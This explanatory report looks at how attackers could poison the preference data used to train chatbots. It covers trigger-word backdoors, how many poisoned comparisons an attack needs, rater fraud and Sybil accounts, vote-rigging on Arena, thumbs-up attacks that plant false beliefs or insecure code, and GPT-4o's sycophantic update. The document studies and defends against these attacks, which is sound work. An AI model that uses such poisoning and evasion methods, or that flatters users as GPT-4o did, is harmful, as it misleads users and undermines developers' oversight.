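The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so either one fits the data. But the task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the name is only one word. A small b_task therefore fits the data as well as a large b_trigger, and the penalty favours the task. When Michael later asks an ordinary question, it contains no list of numbers, so he gets an answer in English.

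The clean lists have the same task, no Michael and no trace of German. They rule out the task as the explanation, which leaves the name. Now Michael's ordinary questions do get German answers. The predicted strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how heavily the penalty weighs on the task and on the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. In the German test, general instruction data indeed had no effect on its own. Honest raters on the attacker's own project, however, would mostly produce data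 of the same kind.

The formula predicts that poisoned examples alone never work, but a second model learned the German trick from 50,000 of them without any clean data. The formula also misses a case where dilution succeeded. With 500 poisoned examples, which were barely enough for the attack to work, the best results in two runs were 10% and 24% German answers with 25,000 clean examples, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. The model trained on batches of 128 examples, and with 200,000 clean examples most batches contained no poison. Dilution did little against 1,500 poisoned examples, where the best result in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean ones.

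### Why attacks without a trigger should still dilute

An attacker who wants to change a model's ordinary behaviour needs enough bad data to outweigh the honest data. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile, for instance), up from 4.8% originally. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples almost eliminated the effect, bringing the rate down to between 3.4% and 6.4%. They then added a trigger to the bad examples but not the ordinary ones. With the trigger present, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned; without it, the rate was about as low as when they had diluted the original attack.

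Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding honest votes dilutes an attacker's votes. Suppose 73% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, and an attacker casts 300 votes for B. The attack reduces the gap to 0.65 if there are 2,700 honest votes, but only to 0.95 if there are 27,000. Adding honest raters does not help if the attacker's 300 votes all concern prompts with a trigger word, because honest raters cast no votes on such prompts.

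Theoretical work on the fewest label flips an attack needs supports the same conclusion. In the simplified DPO model of Yang and colleagues, the lower limit on flipped labels is proportional to g, the distance to the attacker's goal. g sums the pull of all the honest comparisons against that goal, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. But if the goal differs from honest behaviour only when a trigger appears, and the trigger is a separate feature that no honest comparison contains, adding honest data doesn't increase g because it exerts no pull against the goal.

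Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add comparisons to a dataset to impose a complete pattern of behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the original dataset, so the attacker needs a constant share. This is the result a developer relying on dilution would hope for.

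A rare subject could work much like a trigger, though. A project may have 425,000 comparisons, but the attacker's may be the only ones that mention a particular brand of infant formula. In that case, honest votes about poetry or tax returns will do little to correct them, because only honest comparisons that mention the brand dilute the attack.

### Would the count also matter for preference data?

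Nobody has properly tested whether adding honest raters dilutes an attack. All the fine-tuning experiments above trained models to imitate examples. POISONBENCH and the 2023 trigger experiment did use preference comparisons, but they varied the poisoned fraction of a fixed-size dataset, so the number of poisoned comparisons and their share of the dataset rose together, and either could explain the results.

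Preference training may also be harder to poison than imitation. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO test on HH-RLHF in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers with a negative stance toward AI. The attack's success rate on new prompts was only 30% for one model and 7% for another, even though both had learned to prefer the poisoned answer in over 98% of the poisoned training pairs. One possible reason is that DPO only widens the gap between two answers, whereas imitation directly makes the poisoned answer more likely. With RLHF, the chatbot must also write the bad answer itself before it can be rewarded for it. These obstacles could raise the number of comparisons an attacker needs without making that number depend on the size of the dataset.

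A fairly simple experiment would settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons or their share of the dataset. Researchers could add 50, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 poisoned comparisons to sets of 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 honest ones, with and without a trigger. If the number matters, 200 poisoned comparisons should work equally well at all three sizes. If the share matters, 200 among 10,000 should work about as well as 800 among 40,000, so a few runs should match shares exactly. With three random seeds, the basic grid takes 72 runs per training method. Souly and colleagues pretrained the same number of models from scratch, at far greater expense. The experiment should cover both RLHF and DPO, test the finished chatbots as well as the reward models, and keep the number of training steps equal across dataset sizes.

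### The attack in hours of work

The answer makes a large difference to what an attack costs. If one comparison takes three minutes (an assumption, since simple ones go faster and long technical ones much slower), 212 comparisons take 636 minutes, or about 10.6 hours of one rater's work. The 5% that it took to make the finished chatbot harmful comes to about 106 hours, less than three weeks of full-time rating. If the attacker needs a constant share, the work grows with the dataset:

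| Comparisons in the dataset | Work to supply 0.5% | Work to supply 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 10.6 hours | 106 hours |
| 425,000 | 106 hours | 1,063 hours |
| 4,250,000 | 1,063 hours | 10,625 hours |

If the attacker instead needs a constant number of comparisons, the first row applies at every dataset size. The developer who went from 42,500 to 425,000 comparisons, at one to ten dollars each, spent roughly $380,000 to $3.8 million on the added honest ratings, and a triggered attack on the reward model would still take a day or two of work.

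In that case, limiting how many comparisons each rater can submit would help more than enlarging the pool. With a limit of 50, an attacker would need five accounts to submit 212 comparisons, which is an obstacle only if it is hard for one person to get that many.

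## Who gets into paid rater pools, and is one account one person?

Limiting each rater to 50 comparisons only works if the vendor can tell raters apart, but the vendor sees accounts rather than people. One person may run five accounts, or five account holders may give their comparisons to the same chatbot. In both cases, the developer's records show five raters when all the judgements came from one source. Both happen on online work platforms, mostly for the money.

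### Fraud on Mechanical Turk

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, had trouble with fraud several years earlier. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that by 2016 nearly half of the studies in psychology's top journals used data from Mechanical Turk workers. In 2018 researchers found that many respondents weren't reading the questions, an episode they called the "bot crisis". Large proportions of respondents gave contradictory answers to reverse-coded items, which put an earlier question the other way round. Someone who strongly agrees with both "I am usually calm" and "I am usually anxious", for example, is probably answering without reading.

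Many of the so-called bots in online surveys were people. *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* uses the word both for software that fills in surveys and for click farms, where people fill them in indiscriminately for money. It cites Chmielewski and Kucker, who surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in four waves between 2015 and 2019 and found that data quality dropped substantially. Platforms tightened their screening, and the people who profited from fake answers adapted, partly by sharing workarounds on forums.

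Estimates of the share of bad respondents vary widely. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* cites one study in which 27.4% of 709 responses possibly came from bots. In another, researchers classed 94.5% of 271 responses as fraudulent and the rest as suspicious. That team was deliberately studying low-quality data, and neither figure measures the general rate of fraud on Mechanical Turk.

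The same paper mentions a suggested remedy of collecting data from 15% more participants than a study needs. The extra data dilutes bad responses, which makes sense against people who click at random. It would do much less against forty accounts that all click the same way.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Chatbots let workers finish quickly without submitting obvious nonsense. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries they were asked to write. The estimate was based on recordings of their keystrokes and a classifier trained to tell human summaries from generated ones.

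A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave a similar task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that specialises in academic research. Only 53% copied and pasted text, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment. The classifier labelled 55% of the pasted summaries and 9% of the others as machine-written, or about a third of the total. The researchers had picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so this share is probably near the upper end for Prolific at the time.

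More recent figures depend heavily on the platform and the method. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 participants and found signs of AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. Self-reported rates fall in between. In a pilot study for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of respondents on Prolific said they used no AI in their work there, and the rest reported using it only for minor language revisions. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a major platform said they had used a language model for open-ended questions. The generated answers were also more alike than the human ones.

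Self-reports and detection software are both unreliable measures of AI use, so *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also examined workers' ChatGPT histories. The study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, then matched histories donated by 408 weekly ChatGPT users to the same people's work on Prolific. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few workers, but the people who had commissioned the work routinely approved them. This is the best evidence so far on AI use on Prolific, though ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other chatbots. The paper also estimates that fully automated respondents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

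If a few heavy users produce most of the AI-assisted work, a developer can limit the damage by capping comparisons per account, and can solve most of the problem by removing those few accounts. But the routine approvals suggest that ordinary quality control doesn't find these accounts.

All of these studies concern surveys and writing tasks, and it isn't clear how their rates carry over to preference comparisons. A chatbot saves a rater little time when the two answers are short, but it can choose between two long answers about tax law in seconds, while the rater may need twenty minutes. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in comparisons. A generated paragraph has a recognisable style, and pasting it leaves a trace in the keystrokes, but a click on "A" looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot made the choice. Projects that ask raters to write down their reasons at least give reviewers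 some text to examine.

Some contractors who train current chatbots have used AI to do the work. Cox reported in September 2026 that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for this. One said that colleagues lost their jobs for using AI "all the time", and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it, shared what appeared to be a termination letter, and described needing "a little boost" in joyless work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

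The internal instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or explain their suspicions, because that would help contractors avoid detection. These rules are sensible, but they leave the decision to human judgement, and the number of dismissals doesn't show how many people the reviewers missed.

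Covert AI use mainly threatens cross-checking. Suppose three raters judge each comparison, and a share s of the pool simply passes on the verdict of the same chatbot. That chatbot then casts at least two of the three votes on a fraction 3s² − 2s³ of the comparisons:

| Share of raters who follow the chatbot | Comparisons on which it holds a majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 33% | 26% |
| 80% | 90% |

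The first row matches the earlier figure for a coalition with 10% of the pool because these raters behave as a coalition without knowing it. They push the model in the same direction each time, although nobody planned that direction (a later section covers how far different AI judges share their errors).

### Accounts for sale

When an account is sold or rented, someone other than the person who registered it does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates the market for accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns far more than one in India or Kenya for similar work. People in poorer countries therefore try to buy or rent such accounts. Some account owners also look for a "tasker" abroad who will do all the work for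 a share of the pay.

The reporters followed a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. They posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome and heard from "Felix", a man with a Kenyan phone number. Felix wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and said he got ten accounts a day ready for work. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier's system asked for a photo of Bartolome's identity document, so they never learned whether the account would have passed.

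The reporters also tried to buy an account from "Rehan", who asked for $70, then another $30, and, once he had the $100, another $50. They stopped paying and never received the account.

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as an account owner who offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya showed interest. One said he was working on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the earnings. Another, "Mugo", offered a team of taskers with skills in maths, physics and chemistry, but had no accounts left for them because Outlier had blocked 40 of his for fraud.

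These claims come from sellers talking to strangers in a market full of swindlers, and Rehan's behaviour is a good reason to doubt Felix's figure of ten a day. Mugo's claim is a bit more believable, since it is an odd thing to tell a prospective client. It also suggests that Outlier's defences catch people. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning significantly more accounts. Asked whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work, Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

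Even if only some of the claims are true, a vendor's records are a poor guide to where its raters are. A developer who paid for ratings from Canada, Italy and Kenya might have received all of them from Nairobi. The ratings wouldn't necessarily be bad. The man on the Canadian account said that suspensions came from poor-quality work, so a tasker who wants to keep an account has good reason to do the job well. A good Kenyan mathematician is also probably a better judge of a proof than the average account owner. Quality checks therefore don't reveal the arrangement.

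Mugo's 40 accounts would have been nearly enough for a serious attack. With a limit of 50 comparisons per account, the 2,125 or so poisoned comparisons behind Rando and Tramèr's harmful chatbot would take 43 accounts. These would cost about $6,450 at Rehan's final asking price of $150, though that price is a weak guide because nobody delivered an account for it. The developer would also pay the coalition for its ratings, which would offset part of the cost.

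But having an account doesn't get the attacker onto the right project. The man with the Canadian account had received no tasks that week, and another tasker had worked on an Italian account until the project disappeared. An attacker who wants to influence what a chatbot recommends to new parents has to wait until the vendor assigns comparisons on that topic to the accounts. This could waste a lot of the attacker's effort, so it protects the pipeline even though nobody designed it to.

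### Scale AI's spam files

In 2025, two press investigations drew on Scale AI's internal documents. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises Inc. magazine's investigation of a programme called "Bulba Experts". Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale was supposed to supply Google with specialists to help train its models. According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale called spam, which it described as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

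Former workers told Inc. that nobody had vetted the contributors. A former manager said that clients required degrees for some projects but that Scale did not verify them. The manager also recalled the allocations team sending 800 spammers to a single team, where they spammed every task. Many spammers were paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to screen work with ZeroGPT, a detector for generated text. By 2026, the instructions for contractors on OpenAI's projects had banned such tools.

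A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before any data reached customers. The documents are good evidence about who got into the rater pool but weak evidence about the finished models, because outsiders can't check how much spam reached Google.

The second investigation, by Business Insider, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts at several vendors. Meta, which owns Facebook and had just bought 49% of Scale AI, removed about 40 groups and posts. According to the extracts in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Scale's files showed it had struggled for years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts. Duplicates threaten independence more than a spammer with one account does, because someone with several accounts gets several votes and can even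 cross-check their own work.

Both investigations found that Scale had barred contributors from certain countries to reduce cheating. Inc. named Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban removes honest raters along with dishonest ones and leaves a pool drawn from fewer countries, so this anti-fraud measure worked against geographic independence. The ban also makes an account from a permitted country more valuable to the people it excludes.

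### Fraud for money and manipulation for a purpose

Nearly everyone described so far wanted to be paid. Someone who commits fraud for money will choose whichever answer gets past the reviewers with the least effort. A manipulator wants a particular answer to win and may work carefully to avoid attention. Spam filters are built to catch carelessness, so they would probably miss a careful manipulator.

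The contractor who told Cox about sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose falls somewhere between the two. They felt guilty about the job at first and wanted to sabotage the models, and at other times they chose at random. Judging from the interview, they had no further plan and no accomplices.

A lone saboteur can do almost no harm in a large rater pool, and only limited harm in a small one, because the other raters' votes dilute the saboteur's. In a project like Anthropic's in 2022, one of the busiest raters, with about 4% of the data, could have lowered a score gap of 1 only to about 0.86 by always voting for the worse answer.

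None of the reporting by AlgorithmWatch, Landymore or Cox describes a group that coordinated its choices to steer a developer's model. This is only weak evidence that no such group exists. Reporters found the account traders because traders have to advertise, whereas a coalition with a political or commercial aim has good reason to stay hidden. A vendor that discovered one might well prefer not to tell its customers or the public.

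The fraud still matters for security because it shows that one person can control many accounts. Someone who runs forty of them for the wages could also use them to promote a brand, or rent them to someone who will.

### Douceur's result on Sybil accounts

A Sybil account is one of several that look like different people but belong to one person or group. Computer scientists took the name from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), in which the Microsoft researcher John Douceur considered a computer network whose members know one another only through messages, with no central authority to tell them who is who. He asked when they can prevent one participant from posing as many.

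A rater pool could test each newcomer directly by demanding something that is hard to fake, such as the solution to a heavy calculation. But the test can't be harder than the weakest honest member can manage. An attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ρ members (rounded down), so someone with 40 times the computing power of the slowest honest member's laptop gets 40 identities. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine and gain an unlimited number of identities.

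Alternatively, the members could accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. If the rule requires q members to vouch, any q who collude can admit as many invented members as they like. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large network could realistically meet.

One good chemist could pass a paid rater pool's chemistry entrance exam for many accounts, because applicants take it at different times. Passing shows that whoever took the exam knows chemistry, but not whether each account belongs to a different person. Admitting people on the recommendation of existing raters would have the same weakness as other forms of vouching.

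A vendor can avoid Douceur's result by acting as the central authority and tying each account to a government identity document. The protection then depends on how hard it is to get a false or borrowed identity past the vendor. Each vendor also has authority over only its own accounts, so a developer who buys ratings from four vendors that don't compare their lists could get four votes from one person, even if all four check identities perfectly and the person breaks no vendor's rules.

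### What identity checks buy

Opening an extra account takes little more than another email address if the platform doesn't check identity. If it does, the person needs someone else's cooperation or a stolen identity. This makes it much harder to get hundreds of accounts, but it is less of an obstacle for someone who wants five, particularly where account owners are looking for people to take over their work.

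Scale AI checks Outlier workers in several ways. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that under Scale's privacy policy, the company and service providers such as the verification firm Persona may collect selfies, images of identity documents, and audio or video recordings, at sign-up and periodically afterwards. Some projects also require screen monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the monitoring tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute.

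| Check | What it makes harder | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document at sign-up | Opening many accounts alone | That the owner does the work |
| Repeated face checks | Handing the account to someone else | That the owner decides alone |
| Screen images | Using a chatbot during the session | Why the rater chose an answer |

The last column matters most for capture. Forty employees of an infant formula company would pass all of these checks if they signed up under their own names, did their own work and didn't use a chatbot. Identity checks can establish that forty accounts belong to forty different people, which is necessary for independence, but those people may all take orders from the same manager.

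These checks also have to meet a different standard for security than for quality. A vendor that keeps fraudulent accounts below 1% has done well by the standards of survey research, but a project with 10,000 contractors could still have up to 100 bad accounts, more than twice the 43 in the earlier calculation. How much harm those accounts could do depends on whether one person controls them. It also depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of comparisons or a fixed share of them, which is unsettled.

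### What identity checks cost

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), two with Austria's authority and one each with those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, who must pass biometric verification that noyb calls invasive. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). Each complaint concerns an individual worker, and no regulator has ruled on any of them.

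noyb objects to three practices. It alleges that Outlier's website passed data about people at work to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook through advertising and analytics trackers. It also objects to the repeated face and identity checks by Persona, and alleges that Scale left workers' requests for their own data unanswered.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters, according to EconoTimes. The company says it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent. It says it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately.

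Consent is the weak point in that reply. Popular AI points out that Scale's own notice on screen monitoring, dated August 2026, relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR and expressly not on consent. That legal basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. The images may capture private messages or other people's information. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it may keep identity data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the company. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single image.

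Privacy and fraud detection conflict most over keystrokes. Xu and Malkin recommend that researchers record and analyse them to find AI-written answers. The French complaint objects to the collection of similar data, alleging that an analytics tool called Fullstory logged workers' cursor movements and keyboard input. Developers need to monitor typing to get the most reliable evidence of who wrote an answer, whatever the law turns out to require.

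Scale could drop the advertising trackers and answer workers' data requests without making its rater pool easier to infiltrate. The trackers do nothing obvious to show that one account is one person, and answering the requests wouldn't weaken any fraud check. But if regulators forbade repeated face scans and allowed an identity check at sign-up, a European account would become easier to hand over to someone else after sign-up, and European accounts are already among those that traders want most.

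## What happens when anyone can vote?

Vendors check, if imperfectly, who joins a paid rater pool. Public chatbot leaderboards and the thumbs-up buttons in chatbots accept preferences from almost anyone, so they rely mainly on honest people outnumbering the rest.

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals the names. Arena ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, much as a reward model fits scores to raters' choices. Pooling the votes dilutes each visitor's influence, but the votes aren't cross-checked, because visitors write their own prompts and nobody else votes on the same two answers.

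A high rank is worth money. Arena itself raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and it sells AI developers performance analyses based on users' feedback. Some of what visitors write may also be used to train models. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says the company shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models.

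### How many votes it takes to rig a ranking

In January 2025, two groups published estimates of how many false votes it would take to move a model up the ranking. Both ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models and cast no false votes on the real site.

To promote a model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. This turns out to be easy, because each model has its own habits of wording. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on little more than word counts. With well-chosen prompts, these picked out a given model's answers with over 95% accuracy. The simulated attacker voted for the model whenever it seemed to appear and skipped all other pairs:

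| Move | False votes | Prompts sent | False votes relative to the model's existing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 15.6% |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues say that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That holds for six of the eight such moves they simulated among the top five models, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125.

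The 3,127 votes are less than 0.2% of the 1.7 million total, but this share overstates how easy the site is to rig, because votes on other models do little to stabilise Claude's score. Claude had only 47,703 votes of its own, so the last column is the better measure of dilution. Its figures are of the same order as the shares in the poisoning experiments.

The attacker also had to send about 66 prompts for every useful vote, because Arena picks the models at random. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this. A model's Bradley-Terry score depends on the strength of its opponents. If the target has often faced model A, a vote that raises A's score also makes the target's past results against A look better, so the target's score rises too. An attacker who can recognise all the models can therefore use almost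 any pair to help the target.

Min and colleagues tried this on six models that started at around 92nd place on average. After 20,000 prompts, voting only on pairs that included the target model had raised it about four places, and manipulating votes on every pair had raised it about ten. The second method still raised the target five or six places when the target never appeared in a pair. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gains by only about one place on average.

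These figures assume the attacker always knows which models wrote the answers. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess, the two versions of the method gained about five and three places on average, respectively.

### Defences against false votes

Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the full cost as

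cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number each account may take, and the three c's are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. The brackets mean rounding up. Requiring a login makes accounts dearer, a limit on use lowers m, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) makes each action dearer.

How well a per-account limit works depends heavily on whether it counts votes or prompts. Taking Claude from fifth to first requires 63 accounts if each may cast 50 votes, and 4,120 if each may send 50 prompts.

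The site could also refuse to count votes on prompts that someone has already used. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost an attacker another $2.20 per prompt, or about $453,000 for 206,000 prompts, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier each time. However, Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that identified the right model out of 25 for nearly 80% of answers to prompts it had never seen, so the cost could be far lower.

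Both groups also tested ways to detect false votes from voting patterns. Comparing an account's votes with those of typical users caught crude attackers but mostly missed those who voted normally on some pairs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who follows the public ranking to look normal can be detected. Larger alterations make detection easier but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

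Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradict the past record of the two models being compared, a defence that doesn't depend on how many accounts the attacker has. Even with the strictest version, the attacker still gained six or seven of about ten places. The filter would also discard honest votes for a model that did unexpectedly well.

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues approached Arena in 2024, it already had bot protection, usage limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs by the time they published. Arena told them it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The researchers concede that a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote, and that preventing this would be almost impossible.

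### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that changing the top-ranked model in an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes required removing only two. In both votes, the same GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Without those losses, it overtook another GPT-4 version and came first.

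The top ranking was much harder to change on MT-bench, where experts judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing the winner required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the experts and the questions are the likely reason. But MT-bench compares only six models, so the gap between its top models may have been larger. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because when a language model judged the answers instead, changing the winner still required removing 1.67% of the judgments. And in a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games, where nobody votes, removing 17 games was enough to change the top team.

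The result is therefore mostly about models that were nearly tied. The method looks back over votes already cast to find the ones whose removal does the most damage, but an attacker can't delete other people's votes. If removing two votes makes two models swap places, they were practically tied, and a customer could have picked either.

### Arena in late 2026

A practical tie between models still matters to people who bet on the winner. DeFi Rate describes contracts on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket that pay out according to Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026. Someone who holds enough of these contracts could profit from a very small change in the scores. Researchers are also still getting better at recognising anonymous models. *InterPol* (2026) trains a system for the hard cases, in which two models have similar styles and nearly equal ranks.

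Arena's current policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, and it doesn't describe any controls on fraud by voters. The company has published its ranking code, so outsiders can confirm that it counted the released votes correctly, but not that each vote came from a different person.

Most of the policy concerns developers, who can gain an advantage without any false votes. In April 2025, the site criticised Meta for entering a version of Llama 4 without making clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The voters may all have been honest, but Meta had tuned the model to what they liked. The same month, Cohere's *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised private tests that let large developers try several versions and publish only the best result. Arena's *Our Response* disputed parts of this. The 2026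 policy still allows such tests, but if the developer then releases the model, its score is treated as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

### When ratings change the model

A vote on Arena mainly affects a model's rank, whereas a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer can go straight into training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could use thumbs-up feedback to change what a model tells everyone.

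The attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but can't write the answers, so they word the prompts to make the model sometimes give true statements and sometimes false ones, and reward the false ones. In the main test, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs.

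One false claim was about an invented animal called a wag. In multiple-choice questions, the model picked the claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Results differed on open questions. Even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were the attacker's, the model kept its old answers about wags and about false financial news. With 5,000 of 10,000, the attack affected 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, where 200 ratings were enough to make the model write a known security flaw into 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to make it believe something new. The paper calls the results with DPO comparable, but the figures for the invented animal were only about 11% in multiple choice and 5%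 in open answers.

One of their tests bears on whether honest raters dilute an attack. After training with 100 false ratings about the stock market among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. This comes closer than the imitation experiments to the missing test on preference data, and it suggests that the number of bad ratings matters more than their share. But the ordinary ratings came from a general dataset, which probably contained little about the stock market and so didn't contradict the attacker. The attack also looks strongest on multiple-choice tests like this one.

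The set-up is realistic about what a user can do, but much less realistic about what a company would do with the ratings. Hillel and colleagues simulated the whole pipeline, with no filter for odd prompts and no limit per user. GPT-5 produced the unwanted statement in 43% of their attempts, so the first step works on a large commercial model, but they couldn't test whether the ratings would then change the model. If a company did train on such ratings unfiltered, the attack would take very little time. Submitting 200 ratings would take three hours and twenty minutes, assuming one minute each.

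### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented failure of open feedback in a real product involved no known attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

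The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

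ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They lived in many countries, worked for different employers and mostly didn't know one another, so they were about as separate as raters can be. Their separation doesn't help if people everywhere like agreement. Suppose 55% of users prefer the flattering answer. With 100 ratings, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the developer can't be sure that users prefer flattery. A million ratings shrink the margin to about a tenth of a point, which makes the preference clear in the data the model learns from.

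OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this asked the same kind of people the same question again. Some of the company's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

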